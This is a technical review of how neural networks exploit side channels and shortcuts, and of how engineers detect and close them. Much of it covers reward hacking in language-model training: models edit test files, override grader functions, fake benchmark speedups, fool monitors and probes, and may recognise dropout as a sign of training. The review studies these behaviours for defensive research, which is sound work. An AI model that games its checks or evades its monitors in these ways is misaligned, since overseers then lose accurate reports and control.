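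An engineer can remove a channel from a trained network or train a new network without it, and the two tests are easy to confuse. If removing the channel from a trained network makes the score collapse, either the network depended on the channel or the change damaged it in some other way. If a new network trained without the channel scores well, the task doesn't require the channel, but this doesn't show how the old network worked. Removal also misleads when the removed part has a second function, as batch normalisation did in BYOL.

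Restoring a side channel to a system that has almost no others avoids some of these problems. StyleGAN3 had almost no position information without pixel noise, so the large fall in its score when the noise was restored showed the effect of the noise alone.

A third test scrambles the channel's content but keeps its form. Shuffling the pictures among GPUs left every layer of MoCo in place and broke only the link between a picture and its companions. This is usually cleaner than removal, but the scrambling itself can do harm. Brauer and colleagues found that a count or an alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about 10 points less when it was out of order, on questions that add a fact to a number. The ordered filler contained no information about the question, so the disorder itself must have interfered.

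Transplanting content from one example to another gives the most specific evidence. If the output moves towards the donor example's answer, the channel contains that answer, or something that leads to it, and the network uses it. Damage alone would make the output worse without moving it towards that answer. In the transplants between rows of dots, the rate of complete swaps rose from 13% to 22% when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the recipient question wrongly. A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the network may still use the channel. CycleGAN's pattern for a tree didn't always produce a tree on a different map, although the network certainly used such patterns.

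The last test is to try the model on a task where the channel carries no useful information, such as maths problems written after the model's training. If the improvement survives there, it didn't depend on the channel. If it disappears, the new task may be different or too hard, so the experimenter also needs to show that another method improves the model on that task. Wu and colleagues had this control in their tests on new arithmetic problems, where correct rewards steadily improved the model and random rewards didn't.

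If any of these tests finds no leak, that is only weak evidence that none exists unless the test can also find a planted leak, as Kim and colleagues required of theirs.

### Two channels that hide each other

Suppose a network has two channels, A and B, for getting the answer. The third column of this table shows what happens when either channel alone is enough, and the fourth shows what happens when the network needs both.

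| Channel A | Channel B | Leak if either is enough | Leak if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Closed | Open | Yes | No |
| Open | Closed | Yes | No |
| Closed | Closed | No | No |

When either of two channels is enough to carry a leak, closing one at a time leaves the leak unchanged, so an engineer who tests them this way can wrongly conclude that both are harmless. This is roughly how StyleGAN2's pixel noise came to look harmless. If she instead closes both and then reopens each on its own, the leak returns each time.

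When the leak needs both channels, the errors are reversed. For example, a GPU program can replay a stored answer only if it has somewhere to keep the answer between runs and the input repeats. Closing either channel stops the replay. But if the evaluator starts with both closed, opening only one has no effect, so testing them one at a time would wrongly make both look harmless.

So it is worth doing both experiments. With four channels, testing every combination takes 16 runs, while closing each one alone, opening each one alone, and running the two extremes (all open and all closed) takes ten. Those ten runs can still fail to show which channels carry the leak. If it works through A and B together, or through C and D together, no single change to either extreme makes any difference.

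Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to connections inside a network. They prove that removal finds every connection in a group that must work together but can miss some in a group of substitutes, and that restoration has the opposite weakness. Both methods work when contributions simply add up. Their procedure runs both and compares the lists. A connection that only restoration finds is probably one of several substitutes.

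Removing a component can greatly understate its role if other components compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small, an old language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for predicting "Mary". The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times the combined damage of removing them separately.

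Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part in any part-by-part measurement of the intact model. They therefore measure each head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it while they are present

A backup head scores high and an irrelevant head scores about zero. This score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking tested that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time.

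Whether such backups really switch on is disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of them were active all along, pushing against the main component. They had four language models judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons that mattered most in each, and set those neurons to a range of strengths *λ*. A value of 1 is normal, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Between 1 and −1, the contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

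contribution = baseline + *γ* × *λ*

When *γ* is negative, the component opposes the main neurons, so weakening those neurons also reduces the opposition, which looks like a rescue. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, which is decent evidence against a sudden switch. On either account, removing a part once, at one strength, understates what it was doing, and setting it to zero isn't a neutral choice. Turning a channel down in steps helps where the system allows it.

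### Why finding information does not show that a network uses it

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's internal values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on what follows.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this directly by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then froze each network and trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences. For one network design, the probe was right 82.79% of the time, compared with 82.93% when the same design was trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses, where tense could have been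 useful. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word and were learned in earlier training on other text. In a related experiment on the full training set, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%, which is still above chance.

CycleGAN is another example. When Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph, the faint pattern in the map changed far beyond the tree's position. The second network still rebuilt the tree after they masked out the distant changes. A probe trained on those distant pixels might well have detected the tree, even though the network didn't need them to rebuild it.

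High probe scores for position in image classifiers are evidence that a channel can carry some position information. To show that the model uses this information, the experimenter has to change it and see whether the output changes, as it did when researchers altered the padding for some of ResNet-50's filters.

### Networks prefer what is easy to extract

A network may not use a side channel even when one exists. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) say that whether a network uses a feature is affected by the feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

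They built artificial data so that they could vary the two independently. Each example had a core feature, right 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature that was right no more often than that. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its part of the mixture. Each network trained on 3,200 examples. The researchers then tested it on 900 combinations of the two features, laid out evenly, and measured:

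shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best possible classifier's reliance on it

Reliance ranges from −1, when a model's decisions follow only the core feature, to +1, when they follow only the shortcut. Subtracting the best classifier's reliance accounts for the weight a model should give the shortcut, which is a real clue.

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less accurate, and in one plotted example the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Networks that only add and scale their inputs had little bias, but adding a single layer with a sharp-cornered activation function produced one.

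For a simplified two-layer network with such a function, Hermann and colleagues derive when one feature outweighs another:

*a*<sub>1</sub> × *μ*<sub>1</sub> > *a*<sub>2</sub> × *μ*<sub>2</sub>

Here *a* is availability and *μ* is how far apart the feature places the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. By this formula, the less accurate feature wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. This threshold is rough because the derivation relies on several approximations. The experiments on depth used a ratio of 64.

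The effect also appeared in images. A ResNet-18 that classified images by the colours of a circle and a square favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label more accurately. In photographs of birds on land or water, making the background smaller or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown outside their usual setting.

Availability helps explain why networks use side channels. Copying an answer from memory is far easier than multiplying two matrices, and a border of zeros looks the same in every photograph. But availability was fixed before training in these experiments, whereas CycleGAN's pattern became easier to use as training went on. A faint channel isn't necessarily safe if the loss rewards both the sender and the receiver for strengthening it.

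### Planting a shortcut to test the explanations

Many tools are meant to show which parts of an input a network relied on. They often disagree, and in an ordinary network nobody knows the right answer. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts themselves so they would know the right answer.

One study took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and added 20% more examples containing made-up marker words. In the simplest version, one marker determined the label. In another, a marker determined the label only when a second marker was present. In the third, the order of two markers determined the label.

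The first step, before testing any explanation, was to check that the networks had learned to use the markers. On new examples where only the markers determined the label, every network trained with markers scored at least 99.7%. Networks of the same design trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the text predicted the label.

They then used each method to pick the most important words and counted how many of these were planted. BERT is a transformer, and an LSTM is an older design that processes a text word by word. The ranges cover the three collections.

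| Method | BERT, one marker | BERT, two markers | LSTM, one marker | LSTM, two markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the output's response to small changes in a word | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% | 50–56% |
| The same response multiplied by the word's own values | 29–59% | 31–58% | 100% | 35–92% |
| Hiding random words and fitting a simple model (LIME) | 98–100% | 59–88% | 100% | 66–85% |

The method that worked best for BERT found only about half of the paired markers in the LSTM, and a perfect result with one marker could fall to 35% with two. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Anyone who wants to rely on such a tool should first test whether it finds a shortcut of the suspected kind planted in the same type of network.

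Even a good tool of this sort covers only some of the cases in this report, because it ranks the words of the input, which don't include batch statistics, freed memory or untimed streams.

### Looking for a shortcut inside the network

If a shortcut occupied one layer, an engineer could find it and retrain that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested whether shortcuts are confined to one layer by training networks on matched clean and skewed data. In one experiment, they put a handwritten digit in the corner of small photographs from ten classes. The digit was random in the clean version, but matched the class in about 127 of every 128 pictures in the skewed version. On clean test pictures, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.3% after training on the clean version and 25.3% after training on the skewed version.

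They divided the network into six blocks and trained mixed versions in parallel, so that only the data differed. For each block, they took that block from the clean network and trained the other five on skewed pictures to work with it. With the fifth block clean, 66% of the added errors disappeared, the largest reduction from any block. The six reductions add up to about 144%.

They also did the reverse, taking one block from the skewed network and training the other five on clean pictures. No block brought back more than 5.1% of the added errors, and the six percentages add up to only about 11%. The blocks evidently compensate for and depend on one another, so dividing the errors among them makes little sense, as with the truth table, but here within a single network.

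Keeping the first five blocks of the skewed network and training only the last on clean pictures removed 76% of the added errors. Across three datasets and four designs, the figure ranged from 67% to 88%. The earlier blocks still held most of what the networks needed for the intended route, but the last layer was not using it. A probe would probably have found it and made the network appear to be taking the intended route.

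### Testing the claim that training taught a skill

A higher test score alone does not show that a training method taught a model mathematics. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, but training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Adding lorem ipsum to the untrained model's prompt brought it within 9.7 points of the model trained with correct rewards. Neither comparison rules out that the model had already seen the test.

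To support the claim, the developer needs several controls:

1. The original model with a good prompt, including solved examples, so that learning the answer format doesn't count as learning mathematics.
2. The same number of updates with rewards unrelated to the answers. This is the scrambling test applied to training.
3. Test problems newer than the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a benchmark older than the model "can make any reward look useful".
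4. Several runs of every version, with no choosing of the best run by its test score.
5. At least one other family of models.

The comparison with random rewards can also overstate the method's benefit. Training on random rewards sometimes makes a model worse, which widens the gap between the two trained models. Both need to be compared with the untrained model to show which of them changed.

Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to stumble on a fault in the grader can't exploit it, and that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. So even if tests on Llama found no reward hacking, the same training method could still produce it in Qwen.

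Developers also have to use the controls together. Memorised answers, a better format and a favourite habit can each raise the same score, so they can hide one another, as the channels in the truth table do. The gain may persist through memorised answers if a developer fixes only the prompt, or through a better format if they change only the test. The informative run uses new problems and a good prompt, and compares the untrained model, the one trained with random rewards and the one trained with correct rewards. If the last clearly outperforms both others, the correct rewards contributed to the improvement. Finding out whether they taught the skill or brought out one the model already had requires copies of the model from earlier in its training, as in the experiments on OLMo-2.

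## Designing training so that the intended mechanism is learned

Designers have five broad ways to keep a model from using a side channel, and these offer very different guarantees.

| Strategy | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Close the channel | Nothing gets through, whatever the model learns | The designer has to know about the channel, and may lose something useful with it |
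| Fill it with noise | A limit on how much gets through, if the noise is fresh each time | Legitimate information suffers too, and the noise can become a signal |
| Give the surplus a legitimate place | Nothing, but training has less reason to hide it | The designer has to accept the surplus |
| Build in an invariance (a change to the input that must not affect the answer) | An exact version rules out the unwanted dependence; a penalty only discourages it | The designer has to be able to state it, and quality may fall |
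| Detect and penalise | Nothing beyond what the detector catches | Some honest answers get penalised, and the detector has to keep working as the model changes |

### Closing the channel

Closing a channel is the most reliable option because it requires no assumptions about the model. The MoCo team did this by shuffling images among GPUs. Finding every channel is hard, though, and some arise before training starts.

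*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model has to reach a target using each of the given numbers once, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. Training rewards any answer that passes the test, so the model can also earn the reward by changing the target or making the test accept everything.

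Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other models on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning, as many developers do. They kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test. The filter relied on the same weak test, so it let through about 190 cheats, or about 1.2% of the solutions kept. After training on these solutions, several models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

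When the researchers removed the 190 cheats beforehand and repeated the same reinforcement learning, that model's cheating stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any treatment they tried. Removing the cheats required a reliable check of every solution, but only once.

Removing the examples eliminated the source of the model's habit, but the model could still edit the test file, so the exploit remained possible. Khalifa and colleagues also recommend keeping the test in a file that the model can't write to, which rules out that particular edit.

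### Noise that becomes a signal

Noise hides information only if it is unrelated to the answer and redrawn each time. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) drew one faint pattern of random noise for each of two classes of picture and added the same pattern to 30% of that class's training pictures. The networks learned to classify by these patterns, even though people can barely see them.

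Even fresh noise can reveal that noise is being added. Dropout, a common training technique, sets each of a network's internal values to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*), which keeps the average the same. This discourages the network from depending too heavily on any one value. Designers normally switch dropout off after training, so a model that could recognise it would have some evidence about whether it was in training.

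Dropout also differs from ordinary Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every value. For an internal value *x*, the variance that each one adds is:

- dropout: *x*<sup>2</sup> × *p* / (1 − *p*)
- Gaussian noise: *σ*<sup>2</sup>

Dropout with *p* = 0.5 turns a value of 4 into either 0 or 8 but barely changes a value of 0.1. Gaussian noise changes both by the same amount on average, so the two kinds of disturbance can in principle be told apart.

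In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tested whether language models can detect these disturbances. They showed four models two sentences, disturbed the models' internal values for one of them, and asked which sentence it was. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

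The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models simply choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences at random and asked, for example, which sentence was about animals. The models answered more than 95% of these questions correctly over a range of strengths at which they could already locate the disturbance.

Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing it without examples. When the researchers applied dropout, it answered "dropout" 96.2% of the time at the weakest setting and 99.2% at the strongest. When they applied Gaussian noise, it answered "noise" only 4.3% and 15.5% of the time, so it mostly answered "dropout" whichever disturbance they applied. On an even mix of the two, its accuracy would have been about 50% at the weakest setting and 57% at the strongest.

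The evidence is better with the words "masking" and "jitter", between which the model initially had no strong preference. It identified Gaussian noise as jitter up to 89.6% of the time. Unrelated pairs of labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", showed no such pattern. The other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt. With nine pairs of examples, Qwen3-32B averaged just over 70%, while Llama and Olmo improved only modestly.

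The study doesn't show that any model behaves differently in training because of dropout. According to their technical reports, the four models were trained without it. Fornasiere and colleagues do point out that a model would have an incentive to behave differently if training rewarded a different answer from the one it would otherwise give. If it could recognise training, it could give the rewarded answer there and the other answer afterwards. Whether this happens is an open question, and they consider the signal easy to remove. Many recent language models are trained without dropout anyway.

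### A way out of an impossible task

CycleGAN hid a signal in its maps because the loss required it to reconstruct aerial photos from them, including details that a map can't show. Chu and colleagues suggested adding an extra channel to hold those details. A coding test with a wrong expected answer creates a similar problem, since no correct program can pass it. Giving the model an accepted way to report the faulty test would serve the same purpose as the extra channel.

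Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a coding problem comes with a faulty test. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the check accepts any invented summary in the right format. In a third, a customer-service bot can avoid sending its rating link to angry customers.

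Giving models an explicit option to stop without submitting code, or to skip the missing article, greatly reduced exploits on the impossible tasks by models from OpenAI and xAI. For the other models, it made no difference or slightly increased exploits. It worked best on the empty file, where the exploit rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model.

Telling a model not to use the specific exploit helped more widely, lowering the overall rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. The rate fell nearly to zero in a setting where a model could reach its sales quota by logging invalid sales, but it changed much less on the coding problems. This is probably a best case, because the instruction named the exploit. A designer who knows the exploit could often remove it instead.

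All six models tested at low and high reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at high effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting where the trend reversed, and the two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. I think the effect is weak, but its direction suggests that more reasoning won't make models exploit less.

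Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect. In four pairs of open models, the version with this extra training exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. The average increase was 301% on the coding settings and 43% on the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the versions without the extra training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Most of the models in the study date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

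### When the designer can't name the shortcut

StyleGAN3's designers wanted details to move with the object, and they could build this into the network because they could state it exactly. Often designers have no such exact requirement and know only that a task has become suspiciously easy.

Minderer and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, hand the search to a second network. Their method is for artificial tasks such as patch prediction, where a network should learn about objects but may use colour fringes or watermarks instead. The second network, called a lens, receives each picture first and passes on a slightly altered version. The main network trains to solve the task from the altered picture, while the lens trains to make it fail:

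lens loss = *λ* × (difference between the altered and original pictures) − (main network's loss)

Without the first term, the lens could defeat the main network by returning a blank picture. With it, the lens does best by making small changes that greatly harm the main network's performance. A watermark is an ideal target, because it covers few pixels and the main network may depend on it completely. The shape of a dog is spread over much of the picture, so erasing it brings a much larger penalty.

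The lens cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that is also easy to use and can be erased with a small change to the picture, so it might well erase a dog's eyes as well as the watermark. Minderer and colleagues therefore combine features from the altered and original pictures. Adding the lens to SimCLR still lowered the score on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. SimCLR already alters its pictures heavily, so there may have been few shortcuts left to remove.

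*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) notes that the lens is restricted to training without human labels. The lens also changes only the image, so it can paint over a logo but can't alter batch statistics or freed memory.

Dagaev and colleagues start from the same suspicion of easy solutions but leave the pictures alone. They first train a network too small to learn much beyond shortcuts, then give each picture a weight for training the full-size network:

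weight = 1 − (probability that the small network gives the right class)

Each picture's weight is one minus the probability that the small network gives to the right class. A picture at 98% gets a weight of 0.02 and one at 60% gets 0.40, so the second counts twenty times as much. These weights separated pictures with the planted noise pattern from ordinary ones with 90.4% accuracy. Weights from a full-size network managed 70%, the same as calling every picture ordinary, because that network had learned the ordinary pictures too well for the shortcut to stand out.

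Weighting the training examples with the small network's weights made the full-size network rely less on the planted shortcuts, but slightly reduced its accuracy where the shortcuts still worked. Accuracy could fall further on a task that really is easy, because the method would then give less weight to good examples.

### Penalties, filters and altered prompts

Penalising a shortcut depends on a monitor that can recognise it throughout training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors on Qwen3-4B, a small language model learning to solve programming problems. The evaluator ran a function containing the tests, and the model could replace this function by including its own with the same name.

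The work extends a smaller comparison that Wong's team made in December 2025, with three runs of each treatment. Before training, the model tried this exploit in 0.09% of its answers. It learned the exploit after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it cheated in about 79% of its answers to new problems.

The study compared two ways of using a monitor in training. A penalty takes away the reward for a flagged answer, while filtering drops the answer from the update. Some monitors used the true labels, sometimes with deliberate errors. The others were a probe that read the model's activations and a second language model that acted as a judge.

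| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| True labels, some flipped | 90% | 15% cheating on average, nearly all from one run | – |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | No run above 20% cheating | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

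Models trained with more accurate monitors were better at programming, but a monitor's accuracy didn't reliably predict how much the model would cheat. The model cheated less with the probe than with a more accurate monitor.

Some arithmetic explains how a 90% accurate monitor can fail. An answer that passed the tests earned 3.5, and a penalised cheat kept only 0.5 for correct formatting. If the monitor catches nine cheats in ten, the average reward for cheating is:

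0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earns 0.5, so cheating still earns more on average when the model can't solve the problem. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also punish honest answers more heavily when the monitor flags them by mistake.

This suggests that easier problems should reduce cheating, and they did in the 2026 experiments, which used ten runs per treatment. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on a set where it could solve about half the problems from the start.

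Real monitors did worse in the later experiments. In most runs with a standard probe or judge penalty, the model still learned to cheat by writing answers that the monitor misjudged. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well or better, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. The artificial monitors made their errors at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit.

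The probe's earlier success probably came from its training data, which included this same loophole. The standard probe in the later work was trained on other data. A probe trained on examples of the exploit again suppressed cheating, but this helps only if the designer already has such examples. Stronger penalties aren't a simple answer either. Light penalties failed to stop the cheating, and with the heaviest graded penalty from a probe, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers.

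Khalifa and colleagues could detect cheating more easily, because cheating in their task always meant editing a file, and a program can check for that by comparing the file before and after. Their penalties cut cheating to below 20% while honest performance kept improving. Instructions not to touch the tests cut cheating faster but hurt performance more. With the stricter wording the model stopped solving problems altogether, and with the milder wording its performance levelled off near 40%.

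The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares subtracting a fixed amount from the training signal with scaling the signal down in proportion. Scaling worked better because it took the most from highly rewarded cheats and left answers with almost no reward nearly unchanged.

Another treatment, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, then remove that instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model tie the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. In the December 2025 comparison, models trained this way cheated little in some runs and almost all the time in others. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also describes the protection in reinforcement learning as partial, yet reports that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos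 Preview. Anthropic may have had a different aim, since a developer might accept some cheating on tests if the habit doesn't spread to other behaviour.

### Repairing weak graders

A monitor leaves the loophole open and is meant to keep the model from gaining by using it. The alternative is to repair the grader, which *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* does automatically. Three leading models were first asked to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five collections without seeing the graders, and they succeeded on 323 (16%).

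One procedure for repairing graders uses three agents. A hacker, which can read the grader's code, tries to pass without doing the task, and a fixer changes the grader to reject whatever worked. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no new way to cheat or the budget runs out. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

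To test the result on KernelBench, the researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out 15 published exploits in 133 attempts. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0%, and from 76% to 0% when it looked for its own exploits. The improvement was smaller on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers a wide range of command-line work. There, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% for the model's own attacks.

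The fixes also made the graders reject more honest solutions. On Terminal Bench, the share that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, the final grader at first rejected every honest solution in the test. To save time, the researchers had replaced the KernelBench solver with one fixed reference program. That program never used PyTorch's standard command for loading custom kernels, so nothing detected the problem when the fixers blocked the command. After a further repair relaxed the two rules responsible, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed and the exploits still failed.

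The hacker giving up was also a poor sign that the grader was safe. In a version where the hacker couldn't read the grader and the fixers didn't share repairs, the hacker gave up after two rounds, but 52% of the known exploits still worked.

### Exploits that models rarely find

A model will not necessarily use every open channel. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to make models learn to cheat, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The team tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

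Wong and colleagues also used a Qwen 3 model, and it learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems. The results may differ because the exploits differed. In Wong and colleagues' set-up, one trick worked on every problem, so each success made the next one more likely. EleutherAI spread the rewards over many different tricks, some of them difficult.

Models that are equally able to find exploits can also differ in how often they use them without being asked. EleutherAI trained four models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on another 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

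This supports measuring the problem before putting much effort into defences, but it only weakly justifies leaving a known channel open. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested ignored an editable test, but 190 bad examples were enough to make some of those six stop ignoring it.

### Endless patches or a few rules

A fair amount of evidence supports the view that patching exploits never ends. The hacker on KernelBench was still finding new ones after 14 rounds. In one exploit, it slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Some tasks can't have a sound grader in their present form. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

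The opposing view is that a few structural rules cover most cases. The repaired KernelBench grader supports this rather well. Its defences came down to six:

- run the reference and the submission in separate processes
- save the original system functions before loading the submission
- stop the submission from inspecting the program that called it
- reject outputs that postpone their calculation
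- make the clock wait for every stream
- choose random inputs that nobody can predict

Fixers working on 13 other tasks wrote all six defences in the grader that the researchers tested, so a rule learned on one task protected another. Several of these defences match repairs that engineers had already made by hand to kernel benchmarks.

The rules worked so well because all 100 tasks share one grader, and because a reference program defines the right answer. Terminal Bench tasks have little in common beyond some test code, which is probably why so many exploits survived there.

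Rules about processes and clocks help even less when a model grades answers for quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) accept continual patching for such tasks and automate it. While a model trains on counselling or creative writing, a second language model regularly reads its answers and writes penalties for recurring faults that the reward seems to encourage. Training with the reward alone eventually made the answers worse by outside measures, but with the changing penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results.

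The training environment needs its own design rules, in addition to those for the grader. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games in which models nearly always learned to exploit a loophole. In one, they learned to respond safely or unsafely according to a prompt's writing style, because style and the right behaviour went together in training. The researchers argue that this can happen even when the reward is designed correctly. This claim fits the writing-style game better than two of the others. In one of those, the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, and in the other it was a score that the model could edit.

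Wherever a program can check the answer, structural rules should come first: keeping the grader and the reference answer out of the model's reach, measuring from outside, and breaking up accidental patterns in the data. These rules take little effort to reuse and don't depend on guessing what a model will try. Patching can then address the problems that remain, which may be most of them in work such as counselling.
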